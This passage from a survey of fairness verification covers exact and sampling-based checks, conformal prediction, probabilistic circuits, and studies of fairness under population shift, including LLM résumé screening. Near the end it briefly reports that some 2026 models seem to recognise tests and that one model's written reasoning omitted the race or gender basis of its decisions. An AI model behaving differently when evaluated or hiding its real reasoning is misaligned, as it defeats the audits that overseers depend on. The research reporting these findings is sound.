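|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 16.3% | 0.88 |
| 1.66 | 14.9% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 14.2% | 0.76 |
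| 5 | 9.0% | 0.48 |

The same hiring program provably passes the four-fifths threshold when the penalty is 1.5 places and provably fails it when the penalty is 2 places.

A government agency would have to estimate the penalty from data, and would need the college rankings of about 12,000 people in each group to estimate it to within a quarter of a place with 95% confidence. The proof is exact, but it starts from a model that has a margin of error, which someone who reads only the proof could easily miss.

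Albarghouthi and colleagues also try to repair the hiring program by multiplying years of experience by five before subtracting the ranking. FairSquare then proves that the impact ratio is above 0.9, but most of the improvement comes from hiring far more applicants. The repaired program raises most scores and keeps the cutoff at −5, so it hires 87% of applicants outside the protected group and 82% of those in it. If the employer raised the cutoff until the program again hired 18.6% of applicants outside the protected group, the ratio would be only about 0.72.

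The same dependence on the population model appears with programs trained on real data. Albarghouthi and colleagues trained 11 small programs on census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, and treated the predictions as salary decisions. They also added two variants adjusted to favour women. They used three population models to test whether women received the high salary at a rate at least 85% of the rate for men. In the simplest model, all features were independent of one another and of sex. The other two included correlations found in the data.

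With a limit of 15 minutes per stage, FairSquare proved 21 of the 39 cases fair and 11 unfair, and did not settle the other 7. Six of the 13 programs passed under the independent model and failed under a model with correlations, although none of the decision trees among them used sex as an input. The passes under the independent model mean little, because if no feature is related to sex, any program that ignores sex approves men and women at the same rate. A firm could therefore get a certificate of fairness for such a program by assuming independence.

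### Proofs for larger networks

The largest neural network on which FairSquare reached a verdict in 2017 had only two inputs and two hidden units. Later tools replace the SMT solver with arithmetic that takes less computation. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) starts with a box of inputs and calculates bounds on the program's output over the whole box. If the bounds show that every input in the box gets the same decision, the tool adds the box's probability to the total for that decision. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part.

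In the hiring example, one box contains applicants with rankings from 10 to 20 and 10 to 15 years of experience. Experience minus ranking lies between −10 and 5, which includes the cutoff of −5, so the box is undecided. Splitting it at a ranking of 15 leaves one half where the difference is between −5 and 5, and the program hires everyone in it except at a single borderline point, which has zero probability. In the other half the difference is between −10 and 0, so the tool splits that half again. Graphics processors suit these calculations because they can handle many boxes at once.

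In the January 2025 version of the paper, the tool, called PV, took less than a minute on cases that FairSquare couldn't solve in 15 minutes. On a robustness problem for ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. Its bounds are certain, like FairSquare's. Boetius and colleagues also published a harder set of demographic parity problems with increasing numbers of inputs, based on US census data, to find out where such methods stop working.

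Splitting inputs is impractical for images, which have thousands of them. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the network's internal units instead. In the networks it studies, each unit outputs zero (off) if its input is negative and outputs the input unchanged (on) if it is positive. Once the tool has fixed every unit as on or off, the network is a linear formula. For networks with ten hidden layers of 1,024 units each, the better of BaB-prob's two versions settled every test case on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, in an average of seven seconds. PV settled 43% of the same cases within the two-minute limit. PV did better on a benchmark with only five inputs, which is closer to a loan rule with a handful of features. It settled 92% of those cases, compared with 48% for BaB-prob.

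Wang and Tsiotras ask whether a network would still label one particular image correctly at least 95% of the time under random noise. The distribution describes the noise around that image, so these results are not a guarantee about a population. The method is exact in theory, but they estimate the probabilities by sampling, which leaves a chance of error in practice, usually below one in 10,000.

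### Estimating from a sample

Sampling avoids geometry altogether. An auditor draws people at random, runs the rule on each and counts the approvals. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how misleading the count can be:

P( |estimated rate − true rate| > ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

where n is the number of people in the sample and ε is the error that the auditor will tolerate.

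Suppose the auditor wants to know the gap between men's and women's approval rates to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. It is enough to know each rate to within 0.025. The total chance of error can be 5%, so each estimate can have a 2.5% chance of being too far off. The sample from each group must therefore satisfy

2e^(−2n × 0.025²) ≤ 0.025, which gives n ≥ ln(80)/0.00125 ≈ 3,506

About 3,500 men and 3,500 women are enough to estimate both groups' rates and the gap between them. An auditor who needs only the gap can apply Hoeffding's inequality to it directly, which reduces the number to 1,476 per group. The usual textbook approximation gives about 770 per group, but it relies on the estimates following a bell curve, which is only roughly true for a finite sample.

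If an auditor in city B sampled 3,506 people per group and found approval rates of 60% and 42%, the impact ratio would be between 0.63 and 0.77, so the auditor could conclude that it is below four-fifths. With the 500 men and 500 women of the earlier example, each rate could be off by 6.6 points and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.91. The lender knows exactly how it treated those 1,000 people, so the uncertainty is about how it will treat future applicants from the same population.

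Ratios are much harder to estimate when approvals are rare. If an employer hires 4% of men and 3% of women in samples of 3,506, the true rates could be 1.5% and 5.5%, or 6.5% and 0.5%, so the impact ratio could be anything from 0.08 to 3.7.

The number of people required grows much faster with precision than with confidence. Halving the error on the gap to 0.025 takes four times the original number, about 14,000 per group. Reducing the chance of a wrong answer from one in 20 to one in ten billion takes less than six times the original number, about 19,500 per group. The required number doesn't depend on how many people live in the city or how complicated the rule is.

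### VeriFair

An auditor rarely knows in advance how precise the estimate must be. A rough estimate may be enough if the impact ratio is 0.5, but not if it is 0.79. Sampling until the answer looks clear invalidates the calculation above, because the 5% limit applies to only one look at the data and each additional look is another chance to reach a wrong conclusion.

VeriFair, which Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, introduced, uses a version of the inequality that remains valid however often one looks. It repeats these steps:

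1. Draw a simulated applicant from each group and run the decision program on both.
2. Update each group's approval rate and its margin of error.
3. Work out the range of impact ratios that those margins allow.
4. Stop if the whole range is on one side of the threshold, and otherwise draw again.

Because VeriFair can stop sampling at any time, its margins of error are wider. To estimate each rate to within 0.025 with the same confidence as before, it would need about 10,500 people per group, three times the fixed sample.

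VeriFair only needs to run the decision program and the population model, so it can check programs far too complicated for FairSquare. It settled all 39 of the FairSquare cases in under 200 seconds each, with the chance of a wrong answer set to one in ten billion. FairSquare failed to finish four of them within 15 minutes, although it was faster on nine of the smaller ones.

Bastani and colleagues then tested a neural network that classifies sketches by whether they show a dog. They asked whether it recognised dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85% as often as dogs drawn by Americans. The classifier and the population models had more than 16 million parameters in total, while the largest network in the FairSquare tests had 37. VeriFair took about ten minutes and 28,000 sketches to show that the claim was false, as the true ratio was about 0.59. When they changed the threshold from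 0.85 to 0.59, VeriFair had not reached a result after 96 hours.

Neural networks trained to imitate each group's drawings made the sketches in that test, so the result applies to the imitations. A network that drew one group's dogs badly could create a gap that people's drawings don't have. Compared with this risk, a one in ten billion chance of a sampling error hardly matters, so FairSquare's advantage in having no sampling error is also small.

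Sampling also can't prove a claim about every input. If 3,506 random applicants produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one applicant in 1,000 would produce a failure, but can't rule out failures entirely. Bastani and colleagues therefore exclude robustness against deliberate attacks, in which an attacker looks for a single input that fails.

### What "distribution-free" means

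Statisticians call Hoeffding's inequality distribution-free because it requires no assumption about the shape of the population. The distribution of incomes may be a bell curve or have two peaks, and features may be correlated in any way. However, the people in the sample must be drawn independently and at random from the population the claim is about.

A guarantee estimated from a sample applies only to the population sampled, though the word "guarantee" can suggest that it holds in every population. Suppose an auditor samples 3,506 men and 3,506 women in city A and finds equal approval rates. The auditor can be 95% confident that the gap in city A is at most five percentage points. An 18-point gap in city B wouldn't contradict this bound, because nobody in the sample came from city B. A guarantee that covers both cities needs a further assumption about how much they can differ.

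The same condition applies to conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s. It adds a margin of error to the predictions of any model, however the model works. Suppose a lender uses software to estimate applicants' incomes from their bank statements:

1. Take 99 applicants whom the developers didn't use to build the software, and find out their true incomes.
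2. Calculate how far off the software was for each one, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th error on the list, say $6,000.
4. For each new applicant, report the software's estimate plus or minus $6,000.

If the new applicant comes from the same population as the other 99, this range contains their true income with a probability of at least 90%. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the software predicts income badly, but the margin will then be wide.

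The 90% is an average over possible sets of 99 applicants as well as over new applicants. For one particular set, the range could easily contain the true income for 86% of new applicants, or for 94%. The 90% is also an average over groups. If four-fifths of applicants are men, a range that is right for 90% of applicants overall could be right for 95% of men but only 70% of women. The lender can prevent this by calculating a separate margin for each group, if it knows who belongs to which group and has enough people in each.

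All of this fails if the new applicant comes from somewhere else. Applicants in another city might have several part-time jobs, which would make their incomes harder to read from a bank statement. Their errors would tend to come late in the ranking, and the $6,000 range might contain the true income only half the time.

### Weighted model integration

FairSquare works with boxes because exact volumes are hard to compute. Weighted model integration computes exact volumes for populations whose description has a suitable form. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains it as an extension of weighted model counting. Weighted model counting gives each combination of yes-or-no facts a weight and adds up the weights of the combinations that satisfy a logical formula. Integration extends this to numbers such as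 income.

For example, suppose a lender measures income x and savings y on scales from 0 to 1, and approves applicants when x + y is at least 1. Half of applicants are women. For men, every combination of x and y is equally likely. For women, savings are spread evenly but low incomes are more common, with density 2(1 − x). A solver would split the problem into cases by gender and integrate over the approved region in each:

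men: ∫₀¹ x dx = 1/2

women: ∫₀¹ 2(1 − x) × x dx = 1/3

The factor x appears in both integrals because an applicant with income x needs savings of at least 1 − x, which a share x of applicants have. The impact ratio is exactly 2/3. The same integrals also give the overall approval rate, 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, and the share of approved people who are women, (1/6)/(5/12), or 40%.

These integrals are easy because the densities are polynomials and the approved region has straight edges. Polynomials remain polynomials when a solver adds, multiplies or integrates them, and they can approximate other curves to any desired accuracy. A population described by bell curves requires polynomial approximation or sampling, so the result is no longer exact for the original curves. The number of cases is a bigger obstacle, because each yes-or-no fact or neural network unit can double it. Kurscheidt and colleagues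 note that solvers reduce the number by leaving facts undecided when they don't affect the result.

The method's main attraction is that it works for several kinds of models and properties. Morettin and colleagues use it for neural networks and for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Besides fairness and robustness to noise, they check monotonicity, such as whether a higher income ever hurts an applicant, and equivalence, the probability that two models make the same decision. A lender could check equivalence before replacing an old rule to find out how many applicants would get a different answer. Machine learning can also produce the population model, so the lender doesn't have to write it by hand. In 2024 Morettin and colleagues had a prototype, and they acknowledged that several scaling problems kept it from handling large systems.

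### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit is a population model made of sums and products, arranged so that a computer can answer many questions in a single pass. Suppose a lender has two types of applicants. Long-term residents make up 60%, and among them 80% have an income above a set threshold and 70% own homes. Newcomers make up the other 40%, and among them 30% have an income above the threshold and 20% own homes. Within each type, income and home ownership are independent.

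To find the share of applicants who own homes and are above the line, the circuit multiplies within each type and then adds:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36

The circuit ignores a feature by replacing that feature's probability with 1. The share of applicants who own homes, whatever their income, is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. Among homeowners, 0.36/0.50 = 72% have incomes above the line, compared with 60% of all applicants. The circuit therefore represents a correlation between income and home ownership, although the two are uncorrelated within each type.

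The savings grow with the number of features. Thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations, but a circuit with two types needs only 60 probabilities to describe them. Real circuits have many layers of sums and products, and a learning algorithm fits these layers to data.

Different questions require circuits with different structures, and Choi works out which structure suits each one. A circuit restricted so that a question can be answered quickly may describe the population less accurately than an unrestricted model. Choi's experiments in 2022 used tables of personal records, including the COMPAS data. Khosravi (2023) also applied circuits to 784-pixel images of handwritten digits.

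### Why the average decision can be hard to compute

The average output of a simple rule can be hard to compute even when the population is simple to describe. Suppose a lender's scorecard gives applicants a whole number of points for each of 50 yes-or-no facts and approves anyone with at least T points. Each fact is true of half the applicants, independently of the others. The approval rate at a cutoff of T minus the rate at T + 1 is the share of applicants with exactly T points, which is above zero only if the points for some set of facts add up to exactly T.

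Deciding whether such a set exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for every case would also solve many other hard problems quickly. When the points are small whole numbers, a computer can tabulate the possible totals. The problem becomes difficult when the weights have many digits, as weights produced by machine learning usually do. For neural networks, Boetius and colleagues point out that exact probabilistic verification is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to such problems. They add that this doesn't settle which cases a computer can solve in practice. The hardness results also don't rule out good estimates from sampling.

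The average score is easy to calculate from the average of each feature because the score is a weighted sum of the features. This works even when the features are correlated. But the average score doesn't generally determine the average decision or probability that the model produces from it. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, uses an S-shaped curve to convert its score to a probability. Suppose every man has a score of 0, which the curve converts to a probability of 0.50. Among women, 80% have a score of 1 and 20% have a score of −4. Their average score is also 0, but their average probability is 0.59.

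Khosravi proves that computing this kind of average, called the expected prediction, is hard for some families of models, and finds exact methods for others. These methods work for regression models that predict a quantity, if the model and the population circuit have matching structures, and for decision trees with a suitable circuit. For classifiers with an S-shaped curve, the thesis uses approximations. The simplest applies the curve to the average score, which in the example would give 0.50 for both men and women and miss a gap of nine percentage points. To base a guarantee on such a figure, a lender would also need a limit on the error, which it could get by drawing applicants from the circuit and applying Hoeffding's inequality.

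## What has been measured when systems moved to a different population

A proof or a random sample establishes a property for one population, so researchers have to measure whether it holds in another. They have done this for income predictions, medical images, surgical risk scores and, more recently, language models that screen job applicants. Fairness carried over in some cases but not in others, and a good result in the first population was often a poor guide to whether the system would be fair in the new one.

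### Income predictions across states and years

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used US census surveys to test a change like the lender's move from city A to city B. They trained a model in one state to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested it in the other 49. Accuracy varied a good deal between states, as did the gap between the rates at which the model predicted high incomes for Black and white people, and either could get better or worse. A model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in its own state could violate it in another.

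Reaching parity also lowered accuracy by different amounts in different states, from less than one percentage point to nearly five. For the country as a whole, an unadjusted model predicted a high income for white people 17.7 percentage points more often than for Black people, and a single nationwide adjustment cut this gap to 0.3 points. Individual states could still have large gaps, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in a national average.

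Moving a model to a later year made less difference than moving it to another place. Ding and colleagues trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gap between Black and white people hardly changed, and models that satisfied demographic parity in 2014 still satisfied it in 2018. The paper does not explain why, but part of the reason may be that demographic parity depends only on predictions, not on outcomes. If wages rise with inflation, more people in a given job earn over $50,000, which makes an old model less accurate without changing its predictions. Four years is also a short time for a country's population to change, whereas two states can differ greatly in the same year.

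The results also depend on how researchers define the outcome. By 2021, more than 300 fairness papers had used UCI Adult, a 1994 census data set in which the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women earned that much, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would have been correct for nearly nine in ten people in each group. A simple model was 85% accurate overall but 91% accurate for Black people and 93% for women, and higher accuracy is unusual for historically disadvantaged groups. When Ding and colleagues moved the cutoff, the size of the fairness gaps changed, and so did the success of methods for reducing them. A method's results on UCI Adult may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on other tasks.

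Training on newer and larger data didn't close the gap between white and Black people in how often models identified high earners, meaning those with incomes above $50,000. A model trained on about 50,000 people from 1994 identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners, a gap of 11.5 points. One trained on 1.6 million people from 2018 identified 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 14.8 points. The comparison isn't exact, because incomes above $50,000 were much more common by 2018.

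Later researchers have used the same census surveys to test methods meant to work better on new populations. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained models on people in California and tested them in 11 other states, where between 68% and 95% of residents are white. It set a target for the maximum gap in equalized odds. Two standard corrections missed the target in all 11 states, while the paper's own method came closest to the target.

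*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) also trained models on data from California, this time to predict which people on low incomes have public health insurance. Three existing fairness methods performed almost the same as an uncorrected model in all eight test states, including California, so they had little added fairness to carry over to other states. The paper's new method was the fairest in every state, but it predicted poorly in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where far fewer people have this insurance. Fairness and accuracy therefore don't always change together, and either can decline when the population changes. In Ding and colleagues' test over time, fairness lasted while accuracy declined, but their corrected models could lose fairness when used in another state.

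### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on the MIMIC-CXR collection of chest X-rays and tested them on five other collections from around the world. Each model looked for one of three problems (an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung) or for patients with no sign of disease. The researchers compared patients by age, race, sex, and race and sex together. They trained 216 models for each of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, using six training methods with various settings.

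They measured unfairness as how much more often a model missed disease in one group than in another. On MIMIC-CXR, ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Training methods meant to reduce these gaps worked well there, with little loss of overall performance. However, models with smaller gaps in error rates sometimes had larger gaps in calibration.

Yang and colleagues checked whether the models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR also had smaller gaps on the other collections. In 5 of the 16 combinations the correlation was negative, so models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was −0.50 for collapsed lungs, with white men and Black women as the groups. In 3 more combinations it was positive but below 0.5. Overall diagnostic performance was much more predictable, with a strong correlation between MIMIC-CXR and the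 other collections in every combination.

Fairness carried over best for fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, where the correlation between the models' gaps on MIMIC-CXR and their gaps elsewhere was 0.98. A hospital choosing among those models could have picked the one with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR and expected it to be among the fairest elsewhere. The gaps could still have grown, though, because correlation doesn't measure their size. If every rule a lender was considering had twice as large a gap in city B as in city A, the correlation would be 1 even though every gap had doubled.

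In one case, a model that was fair by sex became unfair when it moved. Yang and colleagues trained it on another of the collections, CheXpert, to recognise patients with no sign of disease, and then tested it on MIMIC-CXR. A false positive here means that the model declares an ill patient healthy. On CheXpert, the false positive rate was 0.1 points lower for women than for men, too small a difference to be statistically significant. On MIMIC-CXR it was 3.2 points higher for women. The change can be broken down by group:

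new gap = old gap + change for women − change for men

The false positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and by 0.8 points for men. The model became worse for everyone, but much more so for women. (These figures add up to a gap of 3.0 points, not 3.2, which rounding can only just explain.)

In the loan example, men's approval rate is 60% in both cities, while women's falls from 60% to 42%, so the whole 18-point gap comes from the change for women. The gap would also be 18 points if women's rate stayed at 60% and men's rose to 78%, but the lender would then have to look for the cause among male applicants.

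The breakdown shows whose results changed, but not why. The women at the second hospital may have had different illnesses, or the hospital may have taken or labelled its X-rays differently. Yang and colleagues also describe choosing cutoffs separately for each data set, so part of the change could come from a different cutoff.

A small gap on the original data was an unreliable guide, so they looked for a better way to choose a model before moving it. Across 42 combinations of new data set, task and grouping, they did better on average by choosing the model whose internal calculations revealed least about patients' age, race or sex. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) warns that removing demographic information can create new bias. Its X-ray experiment deleted half of the images of women with the disease from both the training and the test data, so it challenges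 removing this information in general but doesn't show how well doing so works at a new hospital.

Medical researchers often don't check how their software performs elsewhere. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of software that classifies fetal ultrasound images. Only 27 reported results from a centre that had supplied no training data, and accuracy there was lower by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Only 11 compared groups of mothers, and five of those found accuracy gaps of more than five points between groups defined by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy.

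### Tests for the kind of shift

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) introduces a way to find out what has changed between two populations. One of its examples is a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. The researchers trained it on 12,024 cases from two US states, then tested it on 1,924 more cases from the same service and on 1,843 cases from Colombia. An answer counted as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the United States and 12.86 in Colombia.

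To find the cause, the researchers drew a diagram of what influences what. Age and sex affect which conditions people have, and all three affect how the photographs look. The researchers then tested each part of the diagram for a change that the earlier parts couldn't explain.

The loan example shows how such a test works. About 78% of women who apply in city A would repay, compared with 73% in city B. To find out whether women with the same income have become less likely to repay, an analyst gives more weight to city B's higher earners until 60% of the weighted group is above the income line, as in city A. The repayment rate is then 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 60% = 78%, the same as in city A, so the mix of incomes explains the whole difference. If the weighted rate had still been lower, repayment at a given income would have changed too. (A real analyst would have this problem: only the approved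 women have known outcomes.)

In the skin example, the patients' ages, the frequency of some conditions and the photographs all differed between the US and Colombian data. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 categories of condition were significantly more or less common in the Colombian data. The photographs also differed among patients with the same age, sex and condition. For example, older women with one type of skin growth typically had three photographs each in the US data but five in the Colombian data.

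Demographic parity, equalized odds and accuracy each depend on a different aspect of the population staying the same. All of these aspects differed in Colombia, so there was no reason to expect any of the three to carry over.

Schrouff and colleagues also used intensive care records from a hospital in Boston. They trained a model on patients in general units to predict who would stay longer than three days, and tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 to 2.7 percentage points. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, but which groups the model served well and badly changed. For example, it served patients aged 45 to 64 badly in the general units but well in the cardiac units.

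Here too, several things had changed at once. The cardiac patients were older, more often male, and had different medical histories and treatments. After accounting for these differences, the tests found no significant change in laboratory results and vital signs, or in the chance of a long stay. But a test with too few patients can miss a real change, so this result doesn't rule one out. The tests also couldn't examine the reason for each patient's admission, which probably explained many of the other differences, because it was missing from the data.

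Using data from only the general units, the researchers then adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups. This cut the accuracy gap in those units from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment increased the accuracy gap to 11.4 points and the gap in equalized odds from 0.05 to 0.16.

Schrouff and colleagues checked their tests on data where they knew the answer. The tests raised false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended, and correctly identified a shift the researchers had created by removing some younger patients. The results depend on whether the diagram is right, and the tests require some data from the new population.

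### Ten years of surgical risk scores

The population a system serves changes over time, even if the system stays in the same hospitals. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.74 million operations on US veterans between 2013 and 2023. They used the 2013 records to train three models to predict whether a patient will die, develop pneumonia or have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. They then measured the models' performance every quarter for the next ten years.

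From the start, in 2013, the models were between 9 and 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, probably because women had fewer complications, so a prediction of "no complication" was more often right. But two of the models detected a smaller share of the cases that did occur among women than among men. The share was 18 points lower for pneumonia and 14 points lower for returns to hospital.

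Over the decade, the accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. The gap between Black and white patients widened only in the pneumonia model, where accuracy fell for both groups but faster for Black patients. That model was initially 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients, so the gap presumably closed and reversed before it grew. The article reports these changes as statistical trends and charts but doesn't give the size of each in points.

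Calibration gaps between Black and white patients showed no clear trend in any of the models. The calibration gap between men and women narrowed in the pneumonia model, but only because the scores became less reliable for men while staying about the same for women. This made the model fairer by that measure, although it became less fair by another.

A change only in how common complications were (prior shift) can't explain all of this, because it would leave each group's error rates unchanged. Among patients without complications, the share whom the models correctly classed as low-risk also changed, by different amounts for women and men. Something about those patients, or how hospitals recorded them, must have changed as well.

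Davis and colleagues also tested what would have happened if the hospitals had kept the models up to date. A program watched for worsening calibration among all patients together and adjusted the scores when it found any. Over the ten years it adjusted the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The effect on the accuracy gap between women and men was different for each model:

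| Model | Gap in 2013 | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital | 9.6 points | widened | stayed near its original size |
| Death | 12.5 points | widened | widened less |
| Pneumonia | 9.0 points | widened | widened about as much |

Updating helped less, or did harm, on some other measures. It made the pneumonia model more accurate for both Black and white patients but didn't close the accuracy gap that had opened between them. It also improved that model's calibration more for men than for women, so the calibration gap was larger in later years than it would have been without updating. The updated readmission model caught a smaller share of readmissions than it had in 2013.

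One likely reason is that men had 91% of the operations, so an adjustment based on all patients mostly reflects men. Suppose 91% of a lender's applicants are men, and it gives everyone above the income line a score of 0.90. Men's repayment rate then falls to 80% while women's stays at 90%. Among all applicants above the line, about 81% now repay, so the lender lowers the score to 0.81. The new score is nearly right for men but nine points too low for women, whose old score was correct. Average calibration has improved, but the lender may now refuse women it should approve.

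The study covers only veterans, and it compares only Black and white patients because other groups were too small. Davis and colleagues call it exploratory. They used a stricter significance threshold than usual but didn't correct for testing many trends, so a few of the trends may be due to chance.

### An error limit that held without a guarantee

A property sometimes holds after a system moves to a new population, even though no theorem guarantees that it will. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks medical summaries written by a language model. It flags sentences in the original document that seem important but are missing from the summary, so that a doctor can review them. The researchers set its thresholds on example documents, using a method related to conformal prediction. For new documents from the same source, this guarantees with 95% confidence that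 the system will fail to flag, on average, at most 15% of a document's important omissions.

The researchers had five collections of documents, including conversations between doctors and patients, radiology reports and scientific articles. To test whether the 15% error limit held where it was not guaranteed, they set the thresholds on each collection and applied them to the other four, which made 20 transfers. The error stayed within the limit in 19 of them. In the other, from one set of hospital records to another, it was 15.5%.

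The limit held largely because the thresholds were cautious. On the collections for which the researchers had set them, the system missed only 2% to 10% of omissions, so the error could grow considerably before it reached 15%. The cautious thresholds also made more work for doctors. A system that flagged every sentence would meet the limit everywhere but save no time, and in three of the five collections this system flagged 62% to 72% of all the sentences in the original documents.

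A separate limit, with a smaller margin, allows at most 15% of summaries to contain an invented statement that the system hasn't flagged. When Bedi and colleagues set the threshold on short hospital records and applied it to long ones from the same collection, the figure reached 17.5%. Longer summaries have more sentences in which an error can go unflagged.

The results also depended on who judged them. In 15 conversations between doctors and patients, the system missed 6.7% of the omissions that one clinician considered important and 21.0% of those that another did. This resembles a conditional shift, because only the labels differed between the two clinicians. Both percentages are imprecise because the sample was so small.

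### Language models that screen job applicants

Employers have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to screen job applicants. The model's input includes the résumé, the employer's instructions and often a description of the company, so it can change from one employer to another even if the same people apply.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured how context affects language models' hiring decisions. They gave models pairs of résumés that were identical except for signs of race or gender, such as the name, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With simple prompts like those in earlier research, the instruction worked, and interview rates for Black and white candidates were almost equal.

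The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, three leading commercial models of the time invited Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumés. For Mistral Small, a model that anyone can download, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

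The details that mattered were hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés for which one model's decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

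One remedy did carry over. The researchers used invented examples unrelated to the résumés to find patterns of activity inside the downloadable models that correspond to race and gender, then neutralised those patterns while the models ran. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tried. But their tests mostly left out detailed job descriptions, so they were still simpler than real hiring.

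Newer models give different results from older ones on simple tests. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models the same short instructions and 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. One of those four, GPT-5.4-mini (released in March 2026), also showed no clear gap between men and women.

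In this comparison, the decision rule changed and the population stayed the same. If a vendor replaces the model behind a hiring tool, an audit of the old model no longer describes the tool, even if the applicants haven't changed. Gao and colleagues also used one fixed prompt, so a gap near zero in their test doesn't rule out a larger gap with another employer's instructions.

Which gender a model favors can also depend on what the employer asks it to do. Most of the later models in Gao and colleagues' study were slightly more likely to advance women than men. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The two versions of each résumé had the same work history, education and skills. All five models gave higher estimates for the male versions, by an average of between 1%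 and 2.8%.

Part of that gap came from the wording. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", reflecting how people often describe men and women. Keita and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 300 résumés whose male and female versions differed only in name, title and pronouns. Three of four models still gave men higher estimates when told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when told to act as a senior expert. An audit that used only the expert prompt would have missed most of the effect.

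*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) compares earlier studies and suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on the task and the wording of the job advertisement. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran of decisions about hiring, lending and medical priority, in which ties and the order of the options had effects about as large as the demographic differences it was trying to measure. Some 2026 models also show signs of recognising tests, so their behaviour in tests may not represent their behaviour in use.

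## Extending a guarantee to populations that differ from the one tested

A lender that has checked its rule in one city will often want to use it in another before it has any results there. Researchers have developed guarantees that cover such untested populations. Each depends on an assumption about how the new population can differ from the old one, and the old data cannot confirm that assumption.

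### Two populations that fit the same data

The earlier rule, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, approves 62% of men and 62% of women when 70% of each group would repay. Suppose the lender records only whether each applicant's income is above a line, and the rule approves those above it. The lender then opens in a new city, where 62% of men but only 50% of women are above the line. None of the new loans has fallen due yet.

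At least two different populations fit these applications. In one, fewer women would repay, but incomes are distributed as before both among women who would repay and among those who would not (prior shift). In the other, fewer women have incomes above the line, but women at any given income are as likely to repay as before (covariate shift).

| | Prior shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Women above the line | 50% | 50% |
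| Women who would repay | 50% | 64% |
| Share approved, of women who would repay | 80% | 71% |
| Share approved, of women who would not | 20% | 13% |
| Share of approved women who repay | 80% | 90% |

If nothing has changed among men, equalized odds holds under prior shift and fails under covariate shift. The lender's data are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only those data to check equalized odds must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. More applications or more old records would not help. Without any assumption, the share of women who would repay could be anything from 0 to 100%.

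The lender can wait for the loans to fall due, report a range of possible results, or make an assumption about the shift. Once applications arrive, it can calculate approval rates without doing any of these, but before then it needs an assumption for them too.

### Limiting the size of the shift

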